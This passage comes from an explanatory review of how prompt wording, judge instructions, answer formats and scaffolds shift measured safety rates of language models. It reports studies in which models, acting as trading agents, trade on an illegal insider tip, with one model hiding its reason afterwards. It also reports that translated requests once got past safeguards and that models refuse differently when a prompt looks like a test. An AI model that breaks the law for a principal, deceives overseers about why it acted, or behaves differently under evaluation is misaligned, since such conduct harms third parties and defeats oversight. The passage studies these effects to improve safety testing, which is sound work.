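| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8% to 20.0% | 25.1% | 18% |

Six of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and in five of those the rewrite made the model safer. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which did worse in Chinese, with 24 responses changing from safe to unsafe and 2 changing from unsafe to safe. Earlier researchers had found that translating harmful requests into less common languages often got them past GPT-4's safeguards, so translation came to be seen as a dangerous form. Zhou and colleagues found no form that was the most dangerous for every model. They suggest that newer models handle translated requests better, and that some of the earlier successes came from requests that rewriting had made harmless.

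The changes were large enough to reorder the models. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate of the five on the canonical prompt and the second lowest on the hypothetical questions. Part of that drop isn't a real improvement, because the hypothetical versions were the most likely to have lost their harmful intent. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote those versions, and it's unclear whether that made a difference. Still, a single model's rate moved by 3 to 13 points depending on the form, so a gap of two or three points between two models tested in one wording is weak evidence of which is safer.

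The union rates are 1.3 to 2.3 times the canonical rates. They are also 3.3 to 12.9 points higher than the rate for each model's worst single form, so testing with any one form would have missed some failures. On average, one form picked at random exposed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and three exposed 85%. These percentages count only the failures found with these five forms, and a sixth might have exposed more.

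The failures overlapped a good deal across wordings. If each wording had failed on a random set of requests, 26% to 58% of requests would have failed in at least one wording, about twice the share Zhou and colleagues observed. So the models seem to have handled some requests badly in most wordings, and a roughly equal number badly in only some.

Rewrites that lost the original question's intent explain little of this difference. Counting only the rewrites that the judge considered faithful lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate from 27.8% to 25.9% and did not change the rates for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Every model's union rate also stayed above its canonical rate when the hypothetical questions were excluded.

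Wording almost certainly caused the new failures in GPT-4o mini (9.2% of requests) and DeepSeek-V3 (6.2%), the only two models with a measured noise floor of zero. Random variation is harder to rule out for the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap between its union rate and its worst form, at 12.9 points, and some of that gap may be noise.

The zero floor also depends on the temperature, which was 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, running each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. With the wording unchanged, the judge's label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. A rewording study at an ordinary chatbot temperature would have to subtract this kind of variation before attributing any change in results to the wording.

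In the benign control, 6% to 18% of harmless prompts were newly refused in at least one reworded form, while 5% to 13% of harmful requests newly drew unsafe responses. For DeepSeek-V3, the effect on harmless prompts was about three times as large as the effect on harmful ones. That looks more like general inconsistency than a weakening of safety training.

The study has other limits besides its shared translation software. All five models were at least a generation old when the study appeared in August 2026. It covered only English and Chinese, and each test was a single message. The testers also cut responses off at 256 tokens (perhaps 200 English words), so a long response could have ended before it became dangerous. That might help explain an odd result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused fewer requests in Chinese than in English (59% instead of 71%) but had an unsafe rate only about half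 as high in Chinese.

### One scenario in 36 versions

In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) wrote many versions of one situation. Their study for the Aithos Foundation, a group that examines how reliably AI systems make decisions, uses a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in November 2023. The model plays a trading agent for a company in financial trouble and receives an illegal tip about a coming merger. The response counts as unsafe if the model trades on the tip.

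Henselmans and Prinzhorn made nine kinds of change, including new names for the company and the agent, different formatting, reworded sentences and full rewrites. They made four versions of each kind and ran each of the 36 variants 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7.

GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade on the tip in every version. The other four models (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B) often traded, at rates that depended heavily on the version. Llama 3.3's trading rate had a spread of 88.7 points across versions. Three of the four went from trading 0% of the time in one version to between 70% and 88% in another.

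Chance can't account for this spread, because with 300 runs per version, random variation across 36 versions would typically produce a spread of 12 points or less. Henselmans and Prinzhorn also tested the original scenario in six batches of 300 runs, and the rates for those batches differed far less than the rates for the variants.

The results for the company's name are perhaps the most striking, because so little of the text changed. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in 77.3% of runs when the company had its original name, WhiteStone Inc., compared with 53.0% for Granite Capital, 43.0% for Meridian Partners and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. Rewording the whole scenario tended to have larger effects than changing the name or format, though formatting alone made a significant difference for all four models.

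Depending on the version used, someone who tested Llama 3.3 on only one could have reported that it almost never broke the law or that it usually did. The 300 runs give a precise rate for each version, but they all involve the same illegal tip, so the study doesn't show how common such swings are. Changing the wording might have little effect on how Llama 3.3 responds to many other temptations.

### Do changed names and figures preserve the meaning?

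The 36 versions seem to count as wording variants, because trading on the tip is illegal regardless of who manages the portfolio or whether the stock has lost 7% or 8%.

The full rewrites changed more than the figures, however. In the example that Henselmans and Prinzhorn published, the merger became an acquisition, the announcement was now due the next day, and the colleague no longer described the source of the tip as reliable. The trading agent's name changed from Alpha to Gekko, after the crooked financier in the film *Wall Street*. The trade is illegal in both versions, but the deadline could make a model more likely to go through with it, and the vaguer source could make it less likely. The name Gekko might also lead a model to play the part of a crooked trader.

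The 88.7-point difference is a good reason for caution if a bank is thinking of letting the model trade, because the bank will want it to obey the law whatever the company's name or the deadline. The difference is weaker evidence that meaningless changes can reverse a model's decision. The company names are better evidence of that, though even a name has associations. Phoenix, for example, suggests recovery, which could matter when the firm needs to be rescued.

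Henselmans and Prinzhorn also conclude that a model whose decisions depend on a company's name isn't reasoning about morality as people do. That may be true, but they didn't test people on the 36 versions for comparison.

One way to settle disputes about meaning is to ask experts. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, had clinicians judge the original and rewritten versions of each case. It compared the models' answers only on cases where the majority of clinicians gave the same verdict both times. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy about whether a patient needed a visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient's message had an uncertain tone. The study describes its results as a lower bound on sensitivity to surface features. I think that is slightly too strong, because the majority verdict can stay the same while the case becomes less clear, as when one clinician in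 three changes their answer. But the check is much stricter than relying on a researcher's own opinion that two texts mean the same.

Another approach is to report results separately for each kind of change. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this with 2,939 personal dilemmas from an online forum. They separated small text edits, changes in who tells the story, and additions meant to win the model's sympathy. Readers who think a change of narrator alters the question can then ignore only those results.

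### Is the published wording a special case?

All four models that traded on the tip did so more often in the published version of the scenario than on average in the variants. This surprised Henselmans and Prinzhorn, who had expected developers to have trained their models to handle the scenario because it is well known.

The follow-up, *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (Henselmans and Libert, 2026), gave each model 200 new variants of the same scenario, 100 times each. Fifty variants were much shorter than the original, fifty slightly shorter, fifty slightly longer and fifty much longer.

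Claude Sonnet 4 again never traded on the tip. Llama 2, the oldest of the Llama models tested, did so more often as the prompts got longer, and its rate on the published version was typical for prompts of that length. For Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen 2 and two Mistral models, the unsafe rate was highest on the published version and on variants of about the same length. Qwen 3 had an unsafe rate of about 31% on the published version, but close to zero on the much shorter variants and very low on the much longer ones. Llama 3.3 traded in more than 85% of runs with the published version and in about 1% with the much shorter variants. Its rate on the remaining variants was high but varied widely.

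Henselmans and Libert favour the explanation that the training data for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 included the scenario. The original paper describes GPT-4 making the illegal trade and then hiding the reason for it. A later model trained on such text might recognize the opening and continue the story in the same way.

Scheurer and colleagues added a canary string to their dataset, a unique marker that lets developers find a document and leave it out of training. But this works only for texts that contain the marker, so a newspaper article about the insider-trading experiment could remain in the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that, for benchmarks in general, paraphrases, discussions and machine-written imitations of the questions can remain after a developer has removed the exact questions.

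Other results fit the explanation less well. The scenario should not have been in Claude 3 Haiku's training data, which ended too early, yet the model's unsafe rate was highest near the published wording. The longer account of the study, the Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, acknowledges this and suggests that the original combination of length, structure and framing may simply be very effective at producing the illegal trade. Qwen 3's results also point that way. Its unsafe rate was about as high on new variants of similar length as on the published text, whereas a model that had memorized the text should have had its highest rate on the exact wording.

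Many such comparisons don't seem to me to account for selection, which would produce the same pattern without any memorization. Researchers who want to study misbehaviour look for a scenario in which models misbehave, and they publish a wording that works. Almost any change to that wording is then likely to reduce the misbehaviour. The much shorter variants may have reduced it the most, since they have less room to describe the company's troubles and the pressure on the agent.

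Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing several wordings that work equally well on current models, publishing one, and keeping the others private. If later models did worse only on the published wording, training data would be the likely cause. Existing scenarios offer little scope for this comparison. Henselmans, discussing a later study, named only two main candidates published before recent models' training cutoffs, and Claude models don't misbehave in one of the two, the insider-trading scenario.

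The study of harmful requests shows a weak form of the same pattern. Averaged over the five models, the unsafe rate was 12.4% for the published wording, almost the same for the Chinese translations, and lower for the other three forms. This could be due to selection, training data, or just clumsy rewrites that were harder for the models to act on.

Familiarity can also make a system look better than it is. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives evidence from capability tests that recent models have seen the answers. In a music task, for instance, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated the four vocal ranges that a hidden test would check, although the instructions did not mention them. On safety, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that classifiers meant to catch harmful prompts did much worse on newly written prompts than on prompts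 from public benchmarks. A result from a published prompt may therefore understate or overstate a system's safety, and the tester can't assume which.

Wording may also affect results by revealing to the model that it is being tested. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* covers about 32,000 runs with six models. The models refused at different rates when prompts looked like tests than when they looked like ordinary use, but no single added clause changed the rate consistently. Someone rewording a prompt could easily make it look more or less like a test without noticing.

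### Checks that found little movement

Benchmark designers sometimes reword their own prompts to see whether the scores hold. In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a business and had them choose between an option that meets the business goal but risks harming people and a safe option that performs worse. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the goal statement and checked a sample of the paraphrases themselves. They left the rest of the scenario, including both options, unchanged.

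Simhi and colleagues tested four models on paraphrased versions of the test. The share of safe choices changed by less than one percentage point for three of them and rose by 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that paraphrasing has a minimal effect, which fairly describes the averages.

However, the three models that hardly moved had little room to do so. In the original wording, Qwen3-8B failed to make the safe choice in 93% of cases, GPT-5 in 11% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one model that moved, was also the only one near the middle of the scale, at 44%. Its 5-point change could be noise. The benchmark's 1,428 cases of this kind come from 357 scenarios, each repeated with four combinations of figures, so they provide less independent information than 1,428 separate scenarios would. Rerunning the original wording would help show whether the change is noise.

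Rephrasing the goal had little effect in this benchmark, but changing the substance of the prompt had a much larger one. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction stressing the goal's importance, some models' safe choices fell by more than ten points. One would hope that models respond more to a new instruction than to a rephrased goal.

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and were stricter about preserving meaning when the wording changed. In their benchmark, ProtectionBench, a model must choose which of two things to deal with first. In a typical case, rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. Li and colleagues measure how often a model attends to the dog first, although the painting is in more danger. They call neither choice wrong, so this is not a rate of unsafe answers, but wording could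 still influence the choice.

Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once, with instructions to keep every physical detail and the order of the options. Two other models then compared the rewrites with the originals, and Li and colleagues dropped any rewrite that either model rejected, which left 262. Li and colleagues also read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no change in meaning.

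| Model | Chose the person or animal first, original wording | Change after rewording (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | −3.0 points (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | +2.1 points (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | −1.1 points (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | −5.6 points (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of these changes is statistically significant. For the first three models, the intervals rule out an average change of ten points or more, but for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text, they rule out very little. The intervals are wide because the 262 prompts are variations on only 34 physical situations. Li and colleagues say that their result supports robustness to the rewrites they tested but not to rewording in general.

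An average can also hide changes in individual cases. In their tests, each model answered every prompt four times. GLM 5.3 Flash chose the person or animal at least once on 105 prompts (40.08%) in the original wording and on the same number after rewording. We can't tell from these totals alone whether they were the same 105 prompts.

A small exploratory project in mid-2026 covered more variety with much less data. It applied 26 kinds of variation, from typing errors to changes of tone, to tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy on 14 models. The results were inconsistent. More capable models were not generally less affected by the changes, and larger changes to a prompt did not generally have larger effects. The only fairly regular finding was that hypothetical framing made models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones, though a few Llama models accounted for much of that difference.

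The project found no pattern, but this is hard to interpret because it collected so few responses. It used only two or three base prompts for each test and ran each variation of them four times. With two prompts, each variation has eight responses, so a single different response changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The project could not have detected an effect the size of those in ManagerBench or ProtectionBench. For almost all the models, however, sycophancy scores varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording, which suggests that wording had some effect, even if it had no consistent direction.

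### Why the findings differ

The number of cases tested explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that rewording changes the chance of an unsafe response to each request by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A study of one scenario would see large swings. In a study of 370 requests, the changes would mostly cancel if they were independent, and the average change would have a standard deviation of 30 / √370, or about 1.6 points. Equally sensitive models could therefore produce both Llama 3.3's 88.7-point shift on one scenario and a shift of two or three points on a whole benchmark.

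The changes don't cancel out if they go in the same direction, as they did for GPT-4o mini in Chinese. Even when they do cancel out, some users' requests still fail. A hospital that wants to know how many bad answers its chatbot will give in a year can rely mostly on the average, if the tested wordings resemble those its patients use. If one bad answer could be a disaster, the hospital should look at the individual cases and the union rate.

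The effect of a rewrite in percentage points also depends on how often the model already responds unsafely. Doubling the odds of an unsafe response would raise a rate of 50% to 67%, and a rate of 2% to about 4%. The second rise is only about two points, but it nearly doubles the number of harmful responses. The models that refused the insider trade in every version may be just as sensitive to wording as Llama 3.3 in situations where their responses are less certain. Henselmans and Prinzhorn say that the refusals don't establish general robustness. To measure sensitivity to wording, testers would need scenarios in which those models sometimes fail.

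The edits also differed greatly. Simhi and colleagues rephrased one part of a long scenario, Li and colleagues forbade any change to the facts, and Henselmans and Prinzhorn allowed new names and figures. Unsurprisingly, the most permissive rewrites had the largest effects. The measures widen the gap further, because a spread compares the highest and lowest results from many versions, while the benchmark checks compare the original with a single new version. If Henselmans and Prinzhorn had tried only the name Granite Capital, they would have reported a difference of 24 points for Llama 3.3 instead of 88.7.

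A new wording can shift scores a lot without changing which model looks safest. If it raises every model's score by ten points, for example, the ranking stays the same. *AlienBench* (2026), a creativity test that asks models to invent a creature from another planet, therefore measures separately how much the scores differ between two wordings and whether both wordings put the models in the same order. A company choosing between two chatbots needs the ranking, while a regulator with a fixed limit on the unsafe rate needs the scores themselves.

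*AlienBench* is also one of the few rewording tests on models from late 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their scores still changed across its six wordings. This is only weak evidence about how the same models would respond to reworded harmful requests, because a creativity test has no safe answer that models can default to. The studies of harmful requests and illegal trades used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well refuse more consistently, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 already did in the insider-trading scenario, but a low unsafe rate on one published wording wouldn't show that they refuse consistently across wordings.

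## How much of the movement comes from the answer format and the scoring?

Changing the judge's instructions can change the unsafe rate even when every response stays the same. Suppose a model tells the patient that ibuprofen is usually fine for a few days but can raise blood pressure, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A judge instructed to flag any advice that could lead to harm might label this response unsafe, while one instructed to flag only advice that contradicts medical guidelines would probably label it safe.

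The effect of the answer format is harder to isolate. In some safety tests, the model picks a lettered option, and in others it writes freely. Switching between them changes the model's task and usually the scoring method, so a difference in the rate could come from either.

### Twelve sets of instructions for one judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang measured the effect of the judge's instructions. Six models each responded once to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used public collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses 12 times, with different instructions each time. All 12 versions defined harm as specific, actionable information that would help someone carry out the request. They differed in whether they told the judge to check each claim separately or asked for one overall verdict, and in whether they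 gave the judge a persona, such as a senior safety evaluator. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

| Model | Spread across all 12 versions (points) | Largest spread from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

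Simple rewording had more effect than the persona or the claim-by-claim method. For instance, DeepSeek V3's unsafe rate was 20.3% when the judge's instructions began "assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and 37.5% when they began "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content", though few people would expect the second wording to be so much stricter.

The models' ranking varied less across versions than their unsafe rates did. The average rank agreement between versions (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical) was 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest unsafe rate in every version. But models with similar rates did change places. When Zhang resampled the requests, in 84% of the samples the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed between at least two versions. With 12 versions, at least one such difference is quite likely, so this figure makes the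 rankings look less stable than they are. Still, someone choosing between those two models couldn't rely on the result from a single version.

Most of the movement came from copyright requests, whose unsafe rate had a spread of 39.6 points. No other category had a spread above 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it could move the overall rate by about 10 points, and the other six categories together by less than 3. This split is approximate because the paper's category averages don't quite add up to its overall averages. People disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, which gives the judge's instructions more influence. Harassment had no spread, but the judge didn't label any of the responses to its 25 requests harmful under any version of the instructions, so there was nothing for stricter or looser instructions to change.

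DeepSeek V3's rate moved by about 13 points when Zhou and colleagues reworded the requests, and by 24 points when Zhang reworded the judge's instructions. These figures are not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues had no copyright requests and tried only five forms. Outside copyright, changing the scoring and rewording the requests seem to have effects of similar size, around five points or less when averaged over models.

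Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which instructions are right. DeepSeek V3's true rate might be close to 13%, close to 37%, or somewhere else.

Zhang also tried other judge models. GLM-5 had the highest average unsafe rate, at 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. However, GLM-5 received only the third wording of each combination, and those wordings had usually produced the highest rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 too, so the difference may have little to do with GLM-5.

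### Keywords, cut-offs and missing scores

Some tests don't use a model as the judge. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbots, describes three common ways to detect a refusal: a list of stock phrases, a trained classifier, and a model judge. Searching for phrases takes almost no computation, but it can wrongly count a response as a refusal if the response opens with a warning and then helps. It can also miss a polite refusal that uses none of the listed phrases. When Zhou and colleagues tried a phrase detector on their responses, it labelled fewer than 1% of them unsafe, whereas their model judge had labelled 8% to 13% unsafe.

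Keyword scoring can reverse a conclusion. An early version of Gringras's study of scaffolds (the software around a model) used keywords to detect refusals, although the registered plan called for a model judge. The October 2026 version follows the plan and uses Gemini 3 Flash. The two methods agreed poorly on 11,622 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For example, it flagged 39.3% of a set of intermediate steps for leaking information, while the model judge flagged 4.4%. Gringras attributes the disagreement to long, explanatory responses, which the keyword program mistook for partial compliance. A second model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with Gemini's labels about 95% of the time in a large sample, but people did not check the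 labels.

Scoring can also go wrong on multiple-choice tests, because a program has to find the chosen letter in the response before comparing it with the answer key. Llama 4 Maverick often discusses several options before choosing one. When Gringras took the last letter in its response instead of the first, its score on a test of social bias rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment, another program read the pronoun "I" as the answer to a question, which inflated the gap between two agent frameworks from 15 points to 48. The study's specification curve did not reveal this mistake, which Gringras found by reading the raw responses.

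Gringras describes a similar problem in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version of the scaffold study. In a joint exercise, government testers from the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same model the same mathematics test and got different scores. They eventually traced the difference to how they extracted answers and how long they let responses run.

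When a judge gives graded scores, the testers also have to decide where "unsafe" begins. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of how AI agents decide whether to use tools, counts a score of 3 or more out of 5 as harmful. Its judges agreed only moderately about responses from the small model Llama-3.1-8B (a kappa of 0.52), but their overall harm rates were within eight points of each other. The paper attributes the disagreement to responses close to the cut-off. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges agreed much better on borderline responses with two labels than with three, but two labels don't distinguish a slight lapse from a serious one.

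Sometimes the judge gives no score. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a test in which Claude, acting as judge, refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the response was. The safety average therefore came from only four items, but the original results did not show this. The developers now print the number of scored items beside each average.

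### Multiple choice or free text

Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same 220 questions. Five models answered each version twice, once directly and once through a simple scaffold that passed on the whole question. The scaffold made almost no difference overall, but the format often did.

| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference (points) |
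|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI models | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model scored highest. On the multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.1%. With open-ended questions, Opus 4.6 led with 75.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

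Models may be less sycophantic when they write freely, since they no longer see an option that agrees with the user, but the difference in scoring could also raise their scores. Gringras used a program to compare the multiple-choice answers with a key, and Gemini 3 Flash to judge the open-ended ones. Suppose a user states a firm political opinion and asks what the model thinks, and the model writes that both sides have a point. Gemini might accept this as independent, but a multiple-choice question may have no such option. The score could then rise without the model becoming any more willing to contradict the user.

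If the judge had been lenient about everything, the open-ended scores would have risen on all five tests, but the MMLU scores fell. This is some evidence against general leniency, though not conclusive. Some MMLU questions made less sense without their answer options, and removing three that referred to the missing options reduced the gap in the direct condition from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The test of facts about AI had only ten questions, so its confidence interval is wide, from −16 to +15 points. The judge also had separate instructions for each test, so it could have been lenient about sycophancy and strict about general knowledge.

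On the bias test, BBQ, most of the gap came from questions where the passage gives the answer. On those, the score rose from 91.1% to 99.3% when models wrote freely. Hedging would not explain that rise, because it helps on a different set of BBQ questions, where the passage describes two people without saying which of them did something and the right answer is that it doesn't say. A model reviewed 30 of the open-ended bias responses and found none that had been scored too leniently, but Gringras notes that a blind review by people would be a stronger check.

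### When a scaffold drops the answer options

A change of format can happen inside a system without the testers noticing. Gringras's main experiment covers 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety tests, with direct questions and three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds hardly changed the overall share of safe responses. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 points. (Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models. Without that model's results, the fall was 5.6 points.)

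In map-reduce, the model first breaks a question into smaller ones. Separate calls to the same model, known as workers, each answer one of these without seeing the original question. A final call sees the original question and combines the workers' answers. Gringras recorded what each call received for 150 questions. Half of the questions had lettered options, but a program found option markers in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. The workers were in effect answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to use their answers to choose between options the workers had not seen.

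To test whether the missing answer options caused the fall, Gringras gave them back to the workers for 200 questions about truthfulness and bias. Opus 4.6 answered 189 of these safely when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce, and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models. Llama 4 recovered none of its loss, so missing options can't be the whole explanation. Gringras also told the workers to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

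Map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points on the one test without lettered options, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Part of the gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. But the share of harmful requests that Llama 4 refused also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

A hospital that puts its chatbot inside a map-reduce system shouldn't expect a 7.3-point fall, because patients don't send lists of lettered options. But it should worry that the system will lose other information in the same way. If a patient mentions kidney disease and the worker that answers the question about ibuprofen never receives that detail, the advice could be dangerous no matter how good the model is.

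The effect also depended on the model. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over five models changed by only 0.4 points. Llama 4 had little room to get worse, so almost any disruption might have improved its score. Opus 4.6 may have scored lower because it copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the smaller questions for about half of the items, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. Answers were more often sycophantic when the model copied these details, but the analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that the copying was the cause.

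Differences like these make it hard to defend a single safety score for each model. Gringras's G of 0.251, which covers the five models with complete data, has an interval of 0 to 0.879, so the overall score could be nearly useless or quite reliable. The estimate also depends heavily on which tests are included, since it rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test. Even with 12 tests and eight set-ups, the projected G is only 0.51. Some of the disagreement between tests may come from their format and scoring, because three use an answer key and the fourth uses a judge.

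### Separating the scoring from the model's behaviour

The simplest way to isolate the effect of scoring is to rescore the same responses with another judge. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) did this with medical answers. Four models each answered 300 questions twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to list the missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions without it. Many of the questions lacked information that a doctor would need. A response counted as unsafe if it gave a definite diagnosis or treatment on too little information.

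When GPT-5.4-nano judged the responses, the cautious instructions reduced the unsafe rate by about 25 points, from 49.3% to 24.7%. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same responses, the reduction was only 13.1 points. GPT-5.4-nano was the stricter judge, and it raised the two rates by different amounts, so the choice of judge also changed the measured reduction. The gap between the judges varied by model. GPT-5.4-nano gave Gemini 3.5 Flash an unsafe rate 54 points higher than Claude Sonnet 5 did, and Grok 4.3 a rate less than 5 points higher.

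Rescoring can't show which judge is right, so Afrasyab asked physicians to label some of the responses without knowing the judges' verdicts. On the 46 disputed responses they could assess, two physicians agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 every time. In another sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six responses that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones.

That 45% can't be used to correct every rate, because the judge's error rate must depend on the kind of response. A judge that always flagged 45% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 45%, but GPT-5.4-nano reported 24.7% under the cautious instructions. Testers therefore need human labels for each model and condition they want to compare, including labels for responses the judge called safe.

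We can't assume the direction of the error either. A companion study, Afrasyab's *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), had four judges score 200 saved responses. In a sample of 50, the judges approved of the model's caution in 66% to 84% of responses, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved of it in 52%, so the judges were too lenient by that clinician's standard. The other clinician approved of it in 70%, so a single expert would have been an unreliable reference. Leaving out the judge from each model's own provider also changed which model seemed least likely to give overconfident answers.

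People can be unreliable judges too. In the first study, Afrasyab discarded one physician's labels for a set of responses because the physician had called 88% of them unsafe, compared with 6% of another set, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them.

Changing the judge sometimes makes little difference. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which introduces a Bengali safety test, had a second judge rescore all 15,822 responses. The unsafe rate fell from 53.6% to 50.0%, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. In contrast, *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that Gemini flagged failures in 9.7% of conversation turns involving a crisis, and Claude in 30.8%. The paper says its figures for agreement between the judges are not human-validated, so they can't show which judge is more accurate.

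Two judges can also report similar totals while disagreeing about individual responses. When Zhou and colleagues had a second judge check 250 responses, one judge labelled 21 unsafe and the other 19. They agreed on 95.2% of the responses, which implies that only 14 were labelled unsafe by both. These disagreements would hardly affect an overall rate, but they matter more for a union rate, which depends on exactly which requests failed.

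*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested its ranking of models by adding random errors to the labels 1,000 times, and the order remained stable. But the errors in Afrasyab's first study were far from random. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 responses unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 called safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this when it compared judges with human labels on responses to attacks.

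*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test for AI systems that act in physical settings, includes a reasonable human check of model judges. Two experts independently scored 400 responses drawn from all the tested models, then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared five model judges' scores with the experts' agreed scores and reported how often each judge passed a response that the experts had failed. In one part of the test, the best judges did this 5.9% of the time (3 of 51 responses). With so few responses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

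To separate the effect of format from the effect of scoring, testers need to score both multiple-choice and free-text answers in two ways, with a judge and with an answer key. A judge can score multiple-choice answers if the model explains its choice. A person or a model can match each free-text answer to the nearest option, and a program can then check that option against the key. The invented scores below show why this is useful.

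| | Scored with the answer key | Scored by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiple choice** | 60% safe | 68% safe |
| **Open-ended** | 66% safe | 78% safe |

Testers usually score multiple-choice answers with a key and open-ended answers with a judge. Comparing only these two combinations would give a gap of 18 points. In the full table, the format accounts for 6 to 10 of those points, depending on the scoring method.

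Asking for an explanation may change the model's choice, and some free-text answers won't match any option. Testers should count those answers separately, because assigning "both sides have a point" to whichever option seems closest would again make the score depend on the person or model doing the matching.

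## Does rewording change a model's judgement or only its readiness to refuse?

A model that gives more unsafe responses after a rewording may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before but refuse less often. If it only refuses less often, a stricter system prompt could restore the old balance between unsafe responses and needless refusals. If its judgement is worse, a stricter prompt would prevent unsafe responses only by adding needless refusals.

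Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two possibilities. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of jurors. Different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

In this theory, a model refuses a request when the request's apparent danger reaches a threshold. Harmful requests look more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, a question about stabbing a balloon can look more dangerous than a polite request for a phishing email.

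A hit is a refusal of a harmful request, and a false alarm is a refusal of a harmless one. From the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (FA), testers calculate two numbers:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

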